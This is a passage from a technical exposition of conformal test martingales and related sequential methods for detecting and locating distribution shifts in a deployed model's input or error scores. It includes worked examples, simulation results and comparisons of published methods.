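Suppose a new scanner then pushes the scores up so far that every p-value is 0.95. Each image multiplies the wealth by 1.45, so a gambler who starts with 1 has 19.5 after eight images and passes a threshold of 20 at the ninth. With a milder change that spreads the p-values evenly between 0.5 and 1, the same bet takes about 14 images to pass the threshold.

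### Why the ranks are uniform and independent

When three scores without ties arrive one at a time and each is ranked among those received so far, the first always has rank 1, the second has rank 1 or 2, and the third has rank 1, 2 or 3. There are therefore 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 possible rank records. The scores can also arrive in six orders, and each order produces a different record. Under exchangeability every order has probability 1/6, so every record does too. Since 1/6 = 1 × 1/2 × 1/3, the ranks are independent, and each is equally likely to take any of its possible values. The same argument works for n scores, with n! orders and n! records.

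The random number θ then spreads each rank, or group of tied scores, evenly over its own slice of the interval from 0 to 1, so the p-values are independent and uniform whatever the distribution of the scores. Because each p-value is uniform regardless of the earlier ones, a bet whose payoffs average 1 leaves the expected wealth unchanged. The wealth is therefore a test martingale, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm.

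The gambler may use the earlier p-values to choose a bet, but not the raw scores. Betting is possible only because the gambler is limited to ranks. Vovk points out that if the bets had to be fair under every exchangeable distribution to someone who knew the raw scores, the wealth could never move from 1. Any bet on the next score's actual value would be favourable under some distribution.

The same restriction applies to a scoring rule that is updated as inputs arrive. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that assigns 0 to every value already seen and 1 to anything else. With continuous data, the newest input always ranks highest. The hundredth p-value then lies between 0.99 and 1 even though nothing has changed, and betting on high p-values soon causes a false alarm.

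### Learning what to bet on

An operator rarely knows in advance whether a change will raise or lower the scores. The gambler can learn this from the p-values so far, because a bet stays fair as long as the gambler places it before the next p-value appears.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a betting strategy called the Simple Jumper. It divides the initial wealth equally among three accounts, with λ = −1, 0 and 1. Before each input, it takes 1% of every account, pools the money and shares it out equally. After a change, the account betting in the right direction grows and soon holds most of the wealth. The sharing keeps some money in the other accounts in case the direction reverses. Saha and Ramdas instead adjust λ after every p-value, using an optimisation method called the online Newton step.

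All of these bets depend on the average p-value moving away from 0.5. If a failing sensor produced only middling scores, the p-values would crowd around 0.5 and a linear bet would gain nothing. Vovk describes a more flexible strategy that bets on any departure from uniformity. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins, usually ten, and counts the past p-values in each. To avoid extreme bets early, every bin starts with ten imaginary p-values. If 40 of the first 100 real p-values fell in the top bin, the next one to land there multiplies the wealth by that bin's count divided by the average count per bin, (10 + 40)/(10 + 10) = 2.5. This approximates the bet with the highest expected growth in the logarithm of wealth, which multiplies wealth in proportion to how common each p-value really is.

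Vovk tried it on 740 records of absence from work at a Brazilian courier company. The final wealth was 100.5 with the records in their original order and 0.008 after he shuffled them. But the evidence emerged only after about the 650th record, because a gambler who must estimate ten frequencies needs a lot of data before making large bets.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas divide the stream into short blocks and use each block to learn a new ordering of the ranks for the next. The rank positions where the most p-values fell in the previous block now count as high. Since all positions are equally likely before a change, rearranging them by a rule fixed in advance doesn't affect the p-values' distribution. After a change, the gambler only needs to bet on high p-values, even if the original scores moved to the middle.

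### Wealth lost in a quiet period

Most gamblers who play a fair game like this one for long enough still lose nearly all their money. With λ = 1, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. The two factors average 1, but a gambler who gets both is left with 84% of the original sum. When the p-values are uniform, the typical loss is about 4.4% per input. The average wealth stays at 1 because a few runs make extremely large gains.

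After 1,000 quiet inputs the gambler typically has about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ left. Winning that back takes about 120 p-values of 0.95, on top of the nine needed to raise an alarm from a wealth of 1. The delay therefore grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period. More cautious betting loses less, and the Simple Jumper typically loses only 0.4% per input. In simulations by Vovk, Petej and colleagues, its median wealth after a million quiet inputs was still 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

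Detection is slow after a long quiet period even when the bet matches the post-change distribution exactly. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that, for any fraction below 9%, the probability that the delay exceeds that fraction of the quiet period approaches 1 as the period grows. A change after 100,000 inputs would then probably take thousands more to detect.

Liu and colleagues measured the problem on images, using a classifier's entropy as the score and introducing severe corruptions such as blur or noise after up to 8,000 clean images. When the corruption began after 8,000 clean images, the standard conformal test martingale detected none of the changes within 100 images. A monitor that repeatedly restarts its bets and also uses a fixed reference sample detected 82% of them within 100 images.

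### Restarting the evidence

The remedy is to let new gamblers join as the stream goes on, so that one of them starts with fresh money just after the change. CUSUM tracks the most successful gambler and Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the wealth of all of them. Neither has to store every gambler's wealth. If f is the payoff of the latest bet, the two totals follow the rules

CUSUM: Cₙ = f × max(Cₙ₋₁, 1)

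Shiryaev–Roberts: Rₙ = f × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1)

with both starting at 0. Suppose the first three payoffs are 0.8, 1.4 and 1.4. A single gambler ends with 0.8 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.57. CUSUM goes from 0.8 to 1.4 to 1.96, because it discards the initial loss. Shiryaev–Roberts goes from 0.8 to 2.52 to 4.93.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, place both rules in a wider class. An e-detector is a nonnegative running total M whose expected value at any stopping time τ is at most the expected value of τ, provided nothing has changed:

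E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

Shiryaev–Roberts satisfies this because every input adds a gambler who starts with 1 unit. By time τ the gamblers have brought τ units in total, and fair bets can't increase that sum on average. If the monitor raises its alarm when M reaches c, then M_τ is at least c, so the expected time to the first false alarm is also at least c. CUSUM is an e-detector too, since it never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts total.

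The average of several e-detectors built from the same p-values is also an e-detector. An operator who doesn't know which way the scores will move can therefore run Shiryaev–Roberts once with λ = 1 and once with λ = −1, average the two totals, and keep the same threshold and average run length. Averaging totals for different scores, such as entropy and embedding distance, doesn't automatically keep the guarantee. Each total is a valid e-detector given its own score's past p-values, but the other score's past p-values may help predict the next one.

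These procedures no longer bound the false-alarm probability because they keep adding money. Shin and colleagues note that the bound holds again if the gamblers share one unit of wealth and each later gambler starts with a smaller stake. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas set the k-th stake to 1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k). These stakes add up to 1 but shrink slowly, so the gambler who joins after 1,000 quiet inputs starts with about 0.00002, far more than the 2 × 10⁻²⁰ left to one who has been betting since the beginning.

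The table shows roughly how many inputs each procedure needs after a change to raise an alarm, if λ = 1 and every new p-value is 0.95. The version with shared stakes raises its alarm when any one gambler's wealth reaches the threshold.

| Quiet inputs before the change | One gambler, threshold 20 | Shared stakes, threshold 20 | CUSUM, threshold 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 29 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 38 | 31 |
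| 10,000 | 1,226 | 45 | 31 |
| Guarantee | False-alarm probability at most 5% | False-alarm probability at most 5% | Average run length at least 100,000 |

A single gambler is best when the change is likely to come early, for instance in the first days after an installation. For long deployments with a strict limit on false alarms, sharing stakes delays the alarm by only a few inputs for each tenfold increase in the quiet period. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts suit a service that runs for years and can tolerate an occasional false alarm. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts if both use the same threshold, because it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM. CUSUM can match its speed with a lower threshold, which an operator can find by simulation. The operator can simulate uniform random numbers without modelling the data, because conformal p-values are uniform before a change whatever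 the data's distribution.

In simulations by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, restarting with shared stakes shortened the median delay by a factor of up to about 350. That factor depends heavily on the bet they chose for both methods, which typically cuts the wealth by nearly two thirds at every quiet input. A single gambler would do much better with the Simple Jumper.

Restarting can also fail if the gambler keeps the old division of money between bets. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct a case in which the gambler splits the money between a mild bet on low p-values and a stronger bet on high ones. In a quiet period the stronger bet loses more, so nearly all the remaining money is on the mild one. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts then rescale the wealth but keep that split, so when high p-values arrive, most of the money is still bet on low ones. Their own method gives every new gambler a fresh split.

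*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes free software that includes the Simple Jumper, CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and a version with restarts and a bounded false-alarm probability. The software accepts p-values from any source, but the paper warns that Ville's bound doesn't automatically hold for p-values that rank every input against one fixed calibration set.

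### When to retrain: the Wine Quality experiment

Vovk, Petej and colleagues tested the three basic procedures on a public dataset of white and red wines, where the task is to predict a wine's quality from its other recorded properties. They trained a model on 1,000 white wines, then ran the monitor on another 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. The gambler used the Simple Jumper. The alarm thresholds were 100 for the single gambler, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1,000,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts. They repeated this 1,000 times for each score. The table gives the median number of red wines before the alarm for some of the scores.

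| Score | Single gambler | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Signed error of a neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed error of a random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Absolute error of a random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute error of a support vector machine | 720 | 721 | 562 |

The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of procedure. The score that gave the fastest alarms uses no labels, but it would also raise an alarm for a harmless change in the inputs. Dropping the sign of the error roughly tripled the delay for the random forest. With the support vector machine's absolute error, at least a quarter of the runs ended without an alarm.

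The procedures have similar delays because of their thresholds and the length of the quiet period. After 1,000 white wines, the single gambler has about 0.02 of capital left and must multiply it by about 5,000 to reach 100. A fresh CUSUM gambler must multiply its capital by 10,000. Shiryaev–Roberts has the highest threshold but adds up the capital of hundreds of gamblers. After 100,000 white wines, the single gambler would have raised the alarm far too late, so we can learn little about long deployments from this experiment.

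Vovk, Petej and colleagues propose two schedules for deciding when to retrain. Both split the training data into three parts and run three monitors, each with a model trained on two of the parts. Each monitor first processes the part its model hasn't seen and then the live stream. Users still get predictions from a model trained on all three parts.

In the variable schedule, the operator chooses a target lifespan for the model, such as a million inputs, and retrains when two of the three single-gambler wealths reach 100 or two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts totals reach a million. The lifespan varies a lot even when the inputs don't shift. In simulations of a single Shiryaev–Roberts total, the mean time to an alarm was 1.1 million inputs, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000.

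The fixed schedule suits teams that must plan their retraining. The retraining date stays fixed unless two of the three wealths reach 100 or two of the three CUSUM totals reach 400,000. In simulation, a single CUSUM total had less than a 1% chance of reaching 400,000 within a million inputs without a shift. The expected number of false alarms among the three CUSUM totals is therefore below 0.03, so the chance of two or more is below 1.5%. The same bound holds for the wealths, so the total chance that false alarms change the date over those million inputs is at most 3%.

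Both schedules are weakest between about 1,000 and 100,000 inputs, when the single gambler has lost too much and the other thresholds are still very high. Vovk, Petej and colleagues suggest covering this range with a CUSUM threshold equal to four times the number of inputs so far. This rule also has less than a 1% chance of a false alarm within a million inputs, and they note that it could replace the other rules.

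### How new data become normal

In some of the wine runs, the wealth rose after the switch and then stopped rising. In one run that used the random forest's absolute error, it stopped after roughly 900 red wines. By then red wines made up nearly half of the pool, so another red wine no longer looked unusual. Liu and colleagues call this test-time contamination.

Suppose t₀ old scores are followed by new ones that all exceed them. The k-th new score lies above all t₀ old scores and, on average, above half of the k − 1 earlier new ones. The random tie-breaker adds another half on average. The mean p-value is therefore

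(t₀ + (k − 1)/2 + 1/2) / (t₀ + k) = (t₀ + k/2) / (t₀ + k).

With t₀ = 100, the average p-value is close to 1 for the first new score, 0.75 for the hundredth and 0.55 for the nine-hundredth. After about 1,280 new scores, the wealth from the bet with λ = 1 starts to fall, even though every new score still exceeds every old one, because the typical gain from high p-values is now smaller than the typical loss from their spread.

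A change this large would normally cause an alarm within the first dozen inputs. Weaker changes are more likely to be missed. If a new score exceeds an old one with probability A, the mean p-value becomes (A t₀ + k/2)/(t₀ + k). If A = 0.6 and the change comes after only 40 inputs, the logarithm of the wealth would typically rise by only about 6 × (A − 0.5)² × t₀ = 2.4 in total, even with the most profitable λ at every step and however long the monitor ran. That takes the wealth from 1 to about 11, short of the threshold of 20. With 400 old scores, the logarithm could rise by about 24, which is more than enough to reach the threshold.

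Restarting the bets does not help here, because the new bets still use ranks within the same contaminated pool of earlier inputs. An early change that the monitor misses at first may therefore never cause an alarm, whereas a late change usually does eventually.

Monitors that don't use ranks have the same difficulty. Suppose a monitor keeps its false-alarm probability at or below α for every distribution. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for any fixed position of the change, the monitor detects some changes with probability at most slightly above α, even if it runs forever. After an early change, the stream differs from one that always followed the new distribution only in its first few inputs, and waiting doesn't provide any more data from the old distribution.

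The operator can supply the missing old data by running stored scores from a normal period through the monitor before the live ones. The gambler should place no bets during this stage, so that the wealth is still 1 when the live scores begin. With 10,000 stored scores, the mean p-value after a complete separation stays above 0.95 for the first 1,100 new inputs. The stored and live scores must be exchangeable with each other when nothing has changed. Contamination still sets in eventually unless the monitor never adds live scores to its comparison pool.

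## Raising an alarm by comparison with a fixed reference sample

An operator can avoid contamination by storing scores from a period known to be normal and ranking each live score only among those. After a change, the new scores keep their unusual ranks for as long as the change lasts. A growing pool can make shifts much harder to detect. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, only a small fraction of the standard conformal test martingales detected a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%, even when some normal data came first. But freezing the pool makes the ranks dependent on one another, so the usual bets are no longer fair.

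### Why the ranks become dependent

Suppose the reference sample is a single score. The first live score exceeds it with probability 1/2. If it does, the reference score is probably low, and the second live score exceeds it with probability 2/3. (The reference score is the lowest of the three with probability 1/3, and 1/3 divided by 1/2 is 2/3.) Like the coin drawn from a bag in the earlier example, the reference sample has its own bias, and the early ranks are evidence about it.

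Let p̂ be the fraction of the n reference scores at or below a live score. If nothing has changed, p̂ averages 0.5 across reference samples, but for any one sample its average is typically off by about 1/√(12n). For n = 100 this bias is about 0.029, and a gambler who has learned its direction can gain about 0.5% per input, which turns 1 into 20 after roughly 600 inputs. Larger reference samples have smaller biases, but almost every sample has some bias, so a gambler who keeps learning will almost always raise a false alarm eventually. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) simulated this naive monitor and found more false alarms than the permitted 5%, even with large reference samples.

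### Charging each bet for the uncertainty

Shaer and colleagues keep the frozen pool and make every bet slightly unfavourable, by enough to cancel the bias. They call the result a conditional conformal test martingale. It relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's fractions can stray from the true probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference sample, every p̂ lies within

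ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the probability that a fresh normal score would be at or below the same value. At δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.136 for n = 100 and 0.043 for n = 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many reference scores.

A bet has a size η between −1 and 1, positive for high scores and negative for low ones, and its payoff is

1 + κ[η(p̂ − 0.5) − |η|ε], with κ = 1/(0.5 + ε).

The factor κ keeps the payoff between 0 and 2. The term |η|ε is the charge, which Liu and colleagues compare to a tax because the gambler pays it whatever the outcome. With 1,000 reference scores and η = 0.5, a live score with p̂ = 0.95 multiplies the wealth by 1.37, and one in the middle of the reference sample multiplies it by 0.96. With 100 reference scores, these payoffs fall to 1.25 and 0.89.

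We call a reference sample good if all its fractions are within ε of their true values. The bias of a good sample is at most ε, so the charge cancels anything the gambler could gain from the bias. The average payoff is therefore at most 1 when nothing has changed, so Ville's inequality still applies.

Shaer and colleagues define the signal strength Δ as the distance between 0.5 and the average p̂ after the change, minus ε. If Δ is positive, the monitor is certain to raise an alarm eventually, and for a change present from the first input the expected delay is at most of order (1/Δ²) ln(1/(αΔ)). Subtracting ε makes weak shifts undetectable, because if Δ is zero or negative, no constant bet makes the wealth grow on average in the long run. For example, if the scores are normally distributed and a change shifts their mean, a typical reference sample of 100 scores gives a positive Δ only when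 the shift exceeds about half a standard deviation. With 1,000 scores, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations is enough.

Shaer and colleagues compared this monitor, which keeps its reference pool fixed, with one that adds live scores to its pool. Both started from the same reference sample. They used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as noise and blur. Every live image was corrupted, and the score was the entropy of a classifier's predictions. The monitor with the fixed pool raised alarms sooner when there were 500 or more reference images. With only 100, its correction for the limited reference sample was too large, and on the subtlest group of corruptions 9 of 150 runs ended after 37,500 images without an alarm, compared with 4 for the growing pool.

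### Betting against the exact law of the ranks

The dependence between the ranks follows a simple law, so a monitor can also allow for it exactly. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive that law. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 slots. Let Nⱼ be the number of earlier live scores in slot j. If nothing has changed, the t-th live score falls into slot j with probability

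(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t).

Suppose there are two reference scores, 0.2 and 0.4. The first live score has probability 1/3 each of falling below 0.2, between the two, or above 0.4. If it falls above 0.4, the probabilities for the second live score are 1/4, 1/4 and 2/4. If that one also falls above 0.4, the probabilities for the third are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. A run of high scores is therefore less surprising than it looks, because it suggests that the two reference scores happened to be low.

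We can check the law by counting gaps. Before the t-th live score arrives, the n + t − 1 existing scores divide the line into n + t gaps. Under exchangeability, the next score is equally likely to fall into any gap. A slot that already contains Nⱼ live scores consists of Nⱼ + 1 gaps, which gives the formula. Kuang and Xia state their result for i.i.d. data, but this argument needs only exchangeability. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, by contrast, is a theorem about i.i.d. samples.

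The gambler bets by assigning a probability to each slot. The payoff is the probability assigned to the slot that occurs, divided by that slot's true probability. In the example, suppose the gambler assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the slots for the third live score. A score in the top slot then pays 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and any other pays 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the average payoff is 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. If the monitor still treated the slots as equally likely, the payoffs would be 2.4 and 0.3. They would average 1.56, so the gambler's wealth would grow on average even though nothing had changed.

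With many slots, the gambler needs a simpler way to choose the probabilities. Kuang and Xia use a feature, which is a function fixed in advance that gives each slot a value. The payoff is 1 + λZ, where Z is the value of the slot that occurs minus the average value predicted by the law. The order feature rises evenly from the lowest slot to the highest, so the slots in the example have the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a constant to all the values does not change Z. The predicted average for the third live score is 0.7, so a score in the top slot gives Z = 0.3. For the first live score, the predicted average was 0.5, so a score in the top slot would have given Z = 0.5.

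Live scores weaken the later evidence even though they never enter the reference sample. With n reference scores and t live scores, if the change is present from the start, the average of Z shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), so it has halved once there are about as many live scores as reference scores. A strong change raises an alarm long before that if there are 1,000 reference scores, but with only 20, the monitor has to collect most of its evidence within the first few dozen inputs.

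Kuang and Xia ran nine simulations based on those of Shaer and colleagues, with 1,000 reference scores and shifts in the mean of a normal distribution. To detect 80% of the changes, the predictive rank martingale with the order feature needed 10% to 23% fewer inputs than the conditional martingale. For example, it needed 24 inputs instead of 30 for an immediate shift of one standard deviation.

### What each false-alarm bound promises

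The two monitors offer different guarantees. For the conditional martingale, a good reference sample limits the false-alarm probability to α, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of reference samples are good. Nothing limits the false-alarm probability for the others, so the total over the draw of the reference sample and the stream is at most

α + (1 − α)δ.

With α and δ both at 0.05, this comes to 9.75%. With δ = 0.1, the value used in the simulations above, it is 14.5%. The predictive rank martingale has no δ, and its total is at most α.

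An operator can lower the conditional martingale's total false-alarm risk to 5% by splitting it between a bad reference sample and a false alarm with a good one. With δ = 0.025, the alarm threshold must rise from 20 to 39, and the margin ε for 1,000 reference scores grows from 0.043 to 0.047. The drawback is small. The bound is also conservative, because the correction allows for the worst bias a good sample could have. When Kuang and Xia simulated 10,000 unchanged streams of 20,000 normally distributed scores for each of several reference sizes, no monitor's false-alarm rate exceeded 5%.

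The difference matters most to an operator who will use one reference sample for years. Suppose many hospitals each draw their own reference sample and run a predictive rank martingale at α = 0.05. At most 5% of them should ever see a false alarm, but each hospital's risk depends on its sample. Up to a tenth of them could have a risk of 50% or more, since that alone would bring the average to 5%. If one of these hospitals restarted its monitor after a false alarm, it would probably soon see another. With the conditional martingale at δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the hospitals have a risk of at most 5% in each run, including after a restart.

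A stronger guarantee would keep the false-alarm probability at or below α for every reference sample and every distribution. Kuang and Xia prove that a monitor with this guarantee would be useless, because it would detect any change with probability at most α. Their result holds because, for any reference sample and any new distribution, there could be a scanner whose scores have always come from the new distribution, except that one in a million repeats a value from the reference sample. This scanner could have produced exactly that reference sample, though only by an extraordinary coincidence. Its scores have not changed in distribution, so the monitor must raise an alarm with probability at most α. But its live scores are almost indistinguishable from those of a scanner that really has changed to the new distribution, and the difference vanishes as the repeats become rarer. The monitor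 therefore raises an alarm after the real change with probability at most α too.

This theorem is compatible with the guarantee of Shaer and colleagues, which has to hold only for most reference samples. In the example with 20 reference scores, the coincidence has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰ or less, so a guarantee that may fail for 5% of reference samples can fail for the sample where the coincidence occurs.

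Kuang and Xia did find a gap in the conditional martingale's guarantee. Shaer and colleagues state the guarantee for every distribution, but their proof requires scores without ties. When scores were 0 or 1 at random and the reference sample had 1,000 scores, their software raised a false alarm within 200 inputs in all 5,000 runs. A score of 1 has p̂ = 1 and a score of 0 has p̂ near 0.5, so the average p̂ is about 0.75 instead of 0.5. The predictive rank martingale breaks ties at random, and its false-alarm rate was 3.4%. Breaking ties at random would also repair the conditional martingale. Ties are common, for instance when software rounds a classifier's confidence to two decimals.

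### Changes after a long quiet period

Even with a frozen pool, a betting test loses wealth while there is no shift, and the charge adds to the losses. With 1,000 reference scores, δ = 0.1 and a shift of one standard deviation, a constant bet would typically need about 500 inputs after the shift to recover what it lost over 4,000 inputs before it.

Shaer and colleagues limit the losses by learning the size of the bet from past data and setting it to zero whenever it falls below 0.1. In their tests, removing this cut-off or raising it to 0.2 slowed detection. The best cut-off depends on how long the quiet period will last, which nobody knows in advance.

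Liu and colleagues remove the tuning by treating the bet as an investment. The gambler divides the wealth between cash, which never changes in value, an "up" asset that pays what the largest bet on high scores would pay, and a "down" asset that does the same for low scores. A bet of η = 0.3 is the same as holding 30% in the up asset and 70% in cash. The gambler can then use the universal portfolio, a strategy Thomas Cover published in 1991, which spreads the money over every possible fixed division between the assets and lets each part grow or shrink. After 50 inputs, it has at least 1/101 of the wealth that the best fixed division, chosen in hindsight, would have produced.

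A new universal portfolio starts at every input, with its own share of the initial wealth:

share of the portfolio that starts at input s = ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)).

This works like the shared stakes described earlier for growing pools, and each share stays in cash until its portfolio starts. The operator chooses only α and δ. The monitor uses the portfolios only to choose η and then applies the payoff formula of Shaer and colleagues, so it has the same false-alarm bounds of α for a good reference sample and α + (1 − α)δ in total.

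In simulations with 1,000 reference scores and a shift of one standard deviation, the median delays were as follows.

| Quiet inputs before the change | Restarting portfolio | Conditional martingale | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |

The conditional martingale's delay grew by about 43 inputs for every 1,000 quiet inputs, while the restarting portfolio's grew by about 9 inputs for each tenfold increase in the quiet period. The portfolio's lead was smaller with gradual drifts, where it was 2.0 to 2.7 times as fast as the conditional martingale after 4,000 quiet inputs.

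The results were similar in the ImageNet-C experiment described earlier, which had 150 runs for each length of the quiet period, from 15 corruptions and 10 random seeds. With 1,000 reference images and the longest quiet period, 8,000 clean images, the median delay was 51 images for the restarting portfolio and 245 for the conditional martingale. At this reference size, the older methods were faster only when the quiet period was 125 images long. They place no bets during a warm-up, which protects their wealth at first.

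Every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, except that the growing pool had a rate of 10% when it started with 4,000 reference images and at least 500 clean images followed. This doesn't necessarily contradict its guarantee. If runs with the same seed used the same clean images, a false alarm on one set of clean images would have been counted in 15 of the 150 runs, which is exactly 10%.

Some growth in the delay is unavoidable under a bounded false-alarm probability, as explained earlier. Liu and colleagues prove this by dividing the time between inputs t and 2t into m windows of d inputs each. If nothing changes, the probabilities of an alarm in the separate windows add up to at most α, so in at least one window the probability is at most α/m. With 200 windows and α = 0.05, that is 0.00025. Now suppose a change comes at the start of that window and the monitor should raise an alarm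 within it with probability q. Only the d new observations can make the difference, and they suffice only if

d × KL ≥ q ln(m/α) − ln 2,

where KL again measures how far the new distribution departs from the old. Later periods contain more windows, so each window's share of α is smaller and the monitor needs more evidence. The required evidence grows with the logarithm of the quiet period, and the restarting portfolio's expected delay grows at the same rate. The proven bounds are useful only for this rate. For the last row of the table, the upper bound is about 15,000 inputs and the main term of the lower bound is about 5, while the median delay was 54.

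The restarting portfolio also needs a lot of computation, because every input starts another portfolio. The fast version took 43 seconds and 7.8 gigabytes of memory for 12,000 inputs, and a computer with 32 gigabytes can handle about 20,000. A clinic with 100 images a day would reach that limit after more than six months, and a service with 1,000 a day would reach it in 20 days.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Kuang and Xia compare the restarting portfolio with the predictive rank martingale. For a shift of two standard deviations after about 4,000 quiet inputs, the predictive rank martingale needed 113 inputs to detect 80% of the changes, while the restarting portfolio had a median delay of 30 inputs. These measures differ, but the large gap suggests that restarting matters more for late changes than using the exact law does. An operator could combine the two, since a bet against the exact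 law is fair no matter when it starts. The combined monitor would have a total false-alarm probability of at most α.

### How many reference scores are enough

The exact law is most useful when reference data are scarce, such as in the first days after a hospital installs a scanner. Kuang and Xia tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C. The score was again a classifier's entropy. Each trial used 20, 30 or 50 clean images as the reference sample, followed by up to 5,000 severely corrupted images. They ran 150 trials for each reference sample size. The table gives the number of corrupted images each monitor needed to detect 80% of the changes.

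| Monitor | 20 reference images | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive rank martingale, order feature | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Growing pool | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Conditional martingale | More than 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The conditional martingale does badly here because its margin ε is large. With 20 reference images and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.30, so the average p̂ must exceed 0.80 before the wealth can grow steadily. Shaer and colleagues recommend their method only for reference samples of about 500 or more, so its poor result here doesn't show how it performs in its intended use.

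Even the best monitor can't make up for a very small reference sample. Suppose the old scores are normally distributed, and from the first live input onwards their mean is μ standard deviations higher or lower. Kuang and Xia prove that every distribution-free monitor with a total false-alarm probability of at most 5% detects this change with probability at most

Φ(√n |μ| − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For n = 20 and μ = 0.5, this ceiling is about 0.72, however long the monitor runs. For μ = 0.25 it is only 0.30. Bringing the ceiling up to 95% takes 44 reference scores for a shift of half a standard deviation and about 1,080 for a tenth.

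Waiting provides no more data from the old distribution, just as with an early change in a growing pool. Even if an endless stream revealed the new distribution perfectly, the monitor would still have to test whether the n reference scores could have come from it too, and the formula gives the power of the best possible test. If the change comes later, each live input before it counts in this bound as one more observation from the old distribution.

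Shaer and colleagues prove that an alarm is eventually guaranteed, but only for reference samples with a positive Δ. This is consistent with the ceiling, because a small reference sample can by chance resemble the new distribution so closely that Δ is negative.

### Changes that leave the average rank the same

Like the earlier linear bets, the conditional martingale, the restarting portfolio and the order feature all depend on a change in the average rank. If a faulty sensor makes a normally distributed score 1.5 times as variable without moving its centre, as many scores move up as down, so the average rank stays at 0.5.

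For such changes, Kuang and Xia use a dispersion feature, which equals |2u − 1| − 0.5 for a score ranked a fraction u of the way through the reference sample. It is highest at both ends and lowest in the middle. It averages about zero if nothing has changed, about 0.13 for the faulty sensor with a large reference sample, and below zero if the scores crowd together in the middle. They tested this spread and two other symmetric changes, with 1,000 reference scores and 1,000 live ones. The dispersion feature detected almost all of the changes, while the monitors based on the average rank detected almost none.

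An operator who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can bet half the initial wealth on each feature and monitor the total wealth. The false-alarm bound still holds, and at worst the wealth on one feature has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold to raise an alarm. On CIFAR-10-C, the combination needed 40, 28 and 26 images instead of 28, 23 and 20, but in the simulations it also detected the symmetric changes.

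The order and dispersion features miss some changes. Both would still average about zero if every score moved with equal probability to one of two values, a quarter and three quarters of the way up the reference sample. A gambler who counts how often scores fall in each part of the range, like the one with ten bins described earlier, could detect this change. The gambler can also make such bets under the exact law, which allows any probabilities for the slots as long as they depend only on earlier ranks.

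## Locating a change in a stored record by permutation

An alarm may come dozens or thousands of inputs after the change. To date the change, the operator can compute a confidence set from a stored record, such as last month's 1,000 images. The method in this section needs the record's length n to be fixed in advance, for instance by the calendar. If the record ends when a monitor raises an alarm, the number of candidate dates depends on the data, so Saha and Ramdas need a different calibration.

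As before, ξ is the index of the last old observation. The candidates are the positions t = 1, …, n − 1.

### Testing one candidate at a time

If the change came right after observation t, shuffling the observations within each side of that point should not make the record look systematically different. The method tests this separately for every candidate t and keeps the candidates that pass, which statisticians call test inversion.

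Hore and Ramdas call their version CONCH, short for conformal changepoint localization. It uses split permutations, which are reorderings that shuffle the data before t and the data after t but move nothing across. There are t! × (n − t)! of them. The analyst also chooses a plausibility score S_t, a number computed from the ordered record that is high when a change at t seems plausible. The p-value for t is the share of split permutations whose score is no larger than the observed one:

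p_t = (number of split permutations π at t with S_t(π(X)) ≤ S_t(X)) / (t! × (n − t)!).

The confidence set at level 1 − α consists of every t with p_t > α. A small p_t means that a change at t looks less plausible in the actual order than in almost any shuffled order.

The score for a candidate t must depend on the order of observations within each side of t, because the permutations only shuffle within the sides. The difference between the two sides' averages, for example, is the same after every shuffle, so p_t is always 1 and the set never excludes any candidate. The evidence against a wrong candidate comes from the order within one of its sides. If the true changepoint is 400 and the candidate is 350, the right-hand side begins with 50 old observations and continues with new ones. A shuffle scatters those 50 across the whole side, and a good score is lower for the original order than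 for the shuffled ones.

### A record of six observations

In the example record 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, the third observation is the last old one. The example assumes the analyst knows that old scores are normal with mean 0 and new scores are normal with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. It also assumes a reference estimate of 3 for the changepoint, obtained from other data. The plausibility score for a change at t is its log-likelihood minus that of a change at 3.

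For a single observation x, the logarithm of the old density divided by the new one is

ℓ(x) = (x − 2)²/2 − x²/2 = 2 − 2x,

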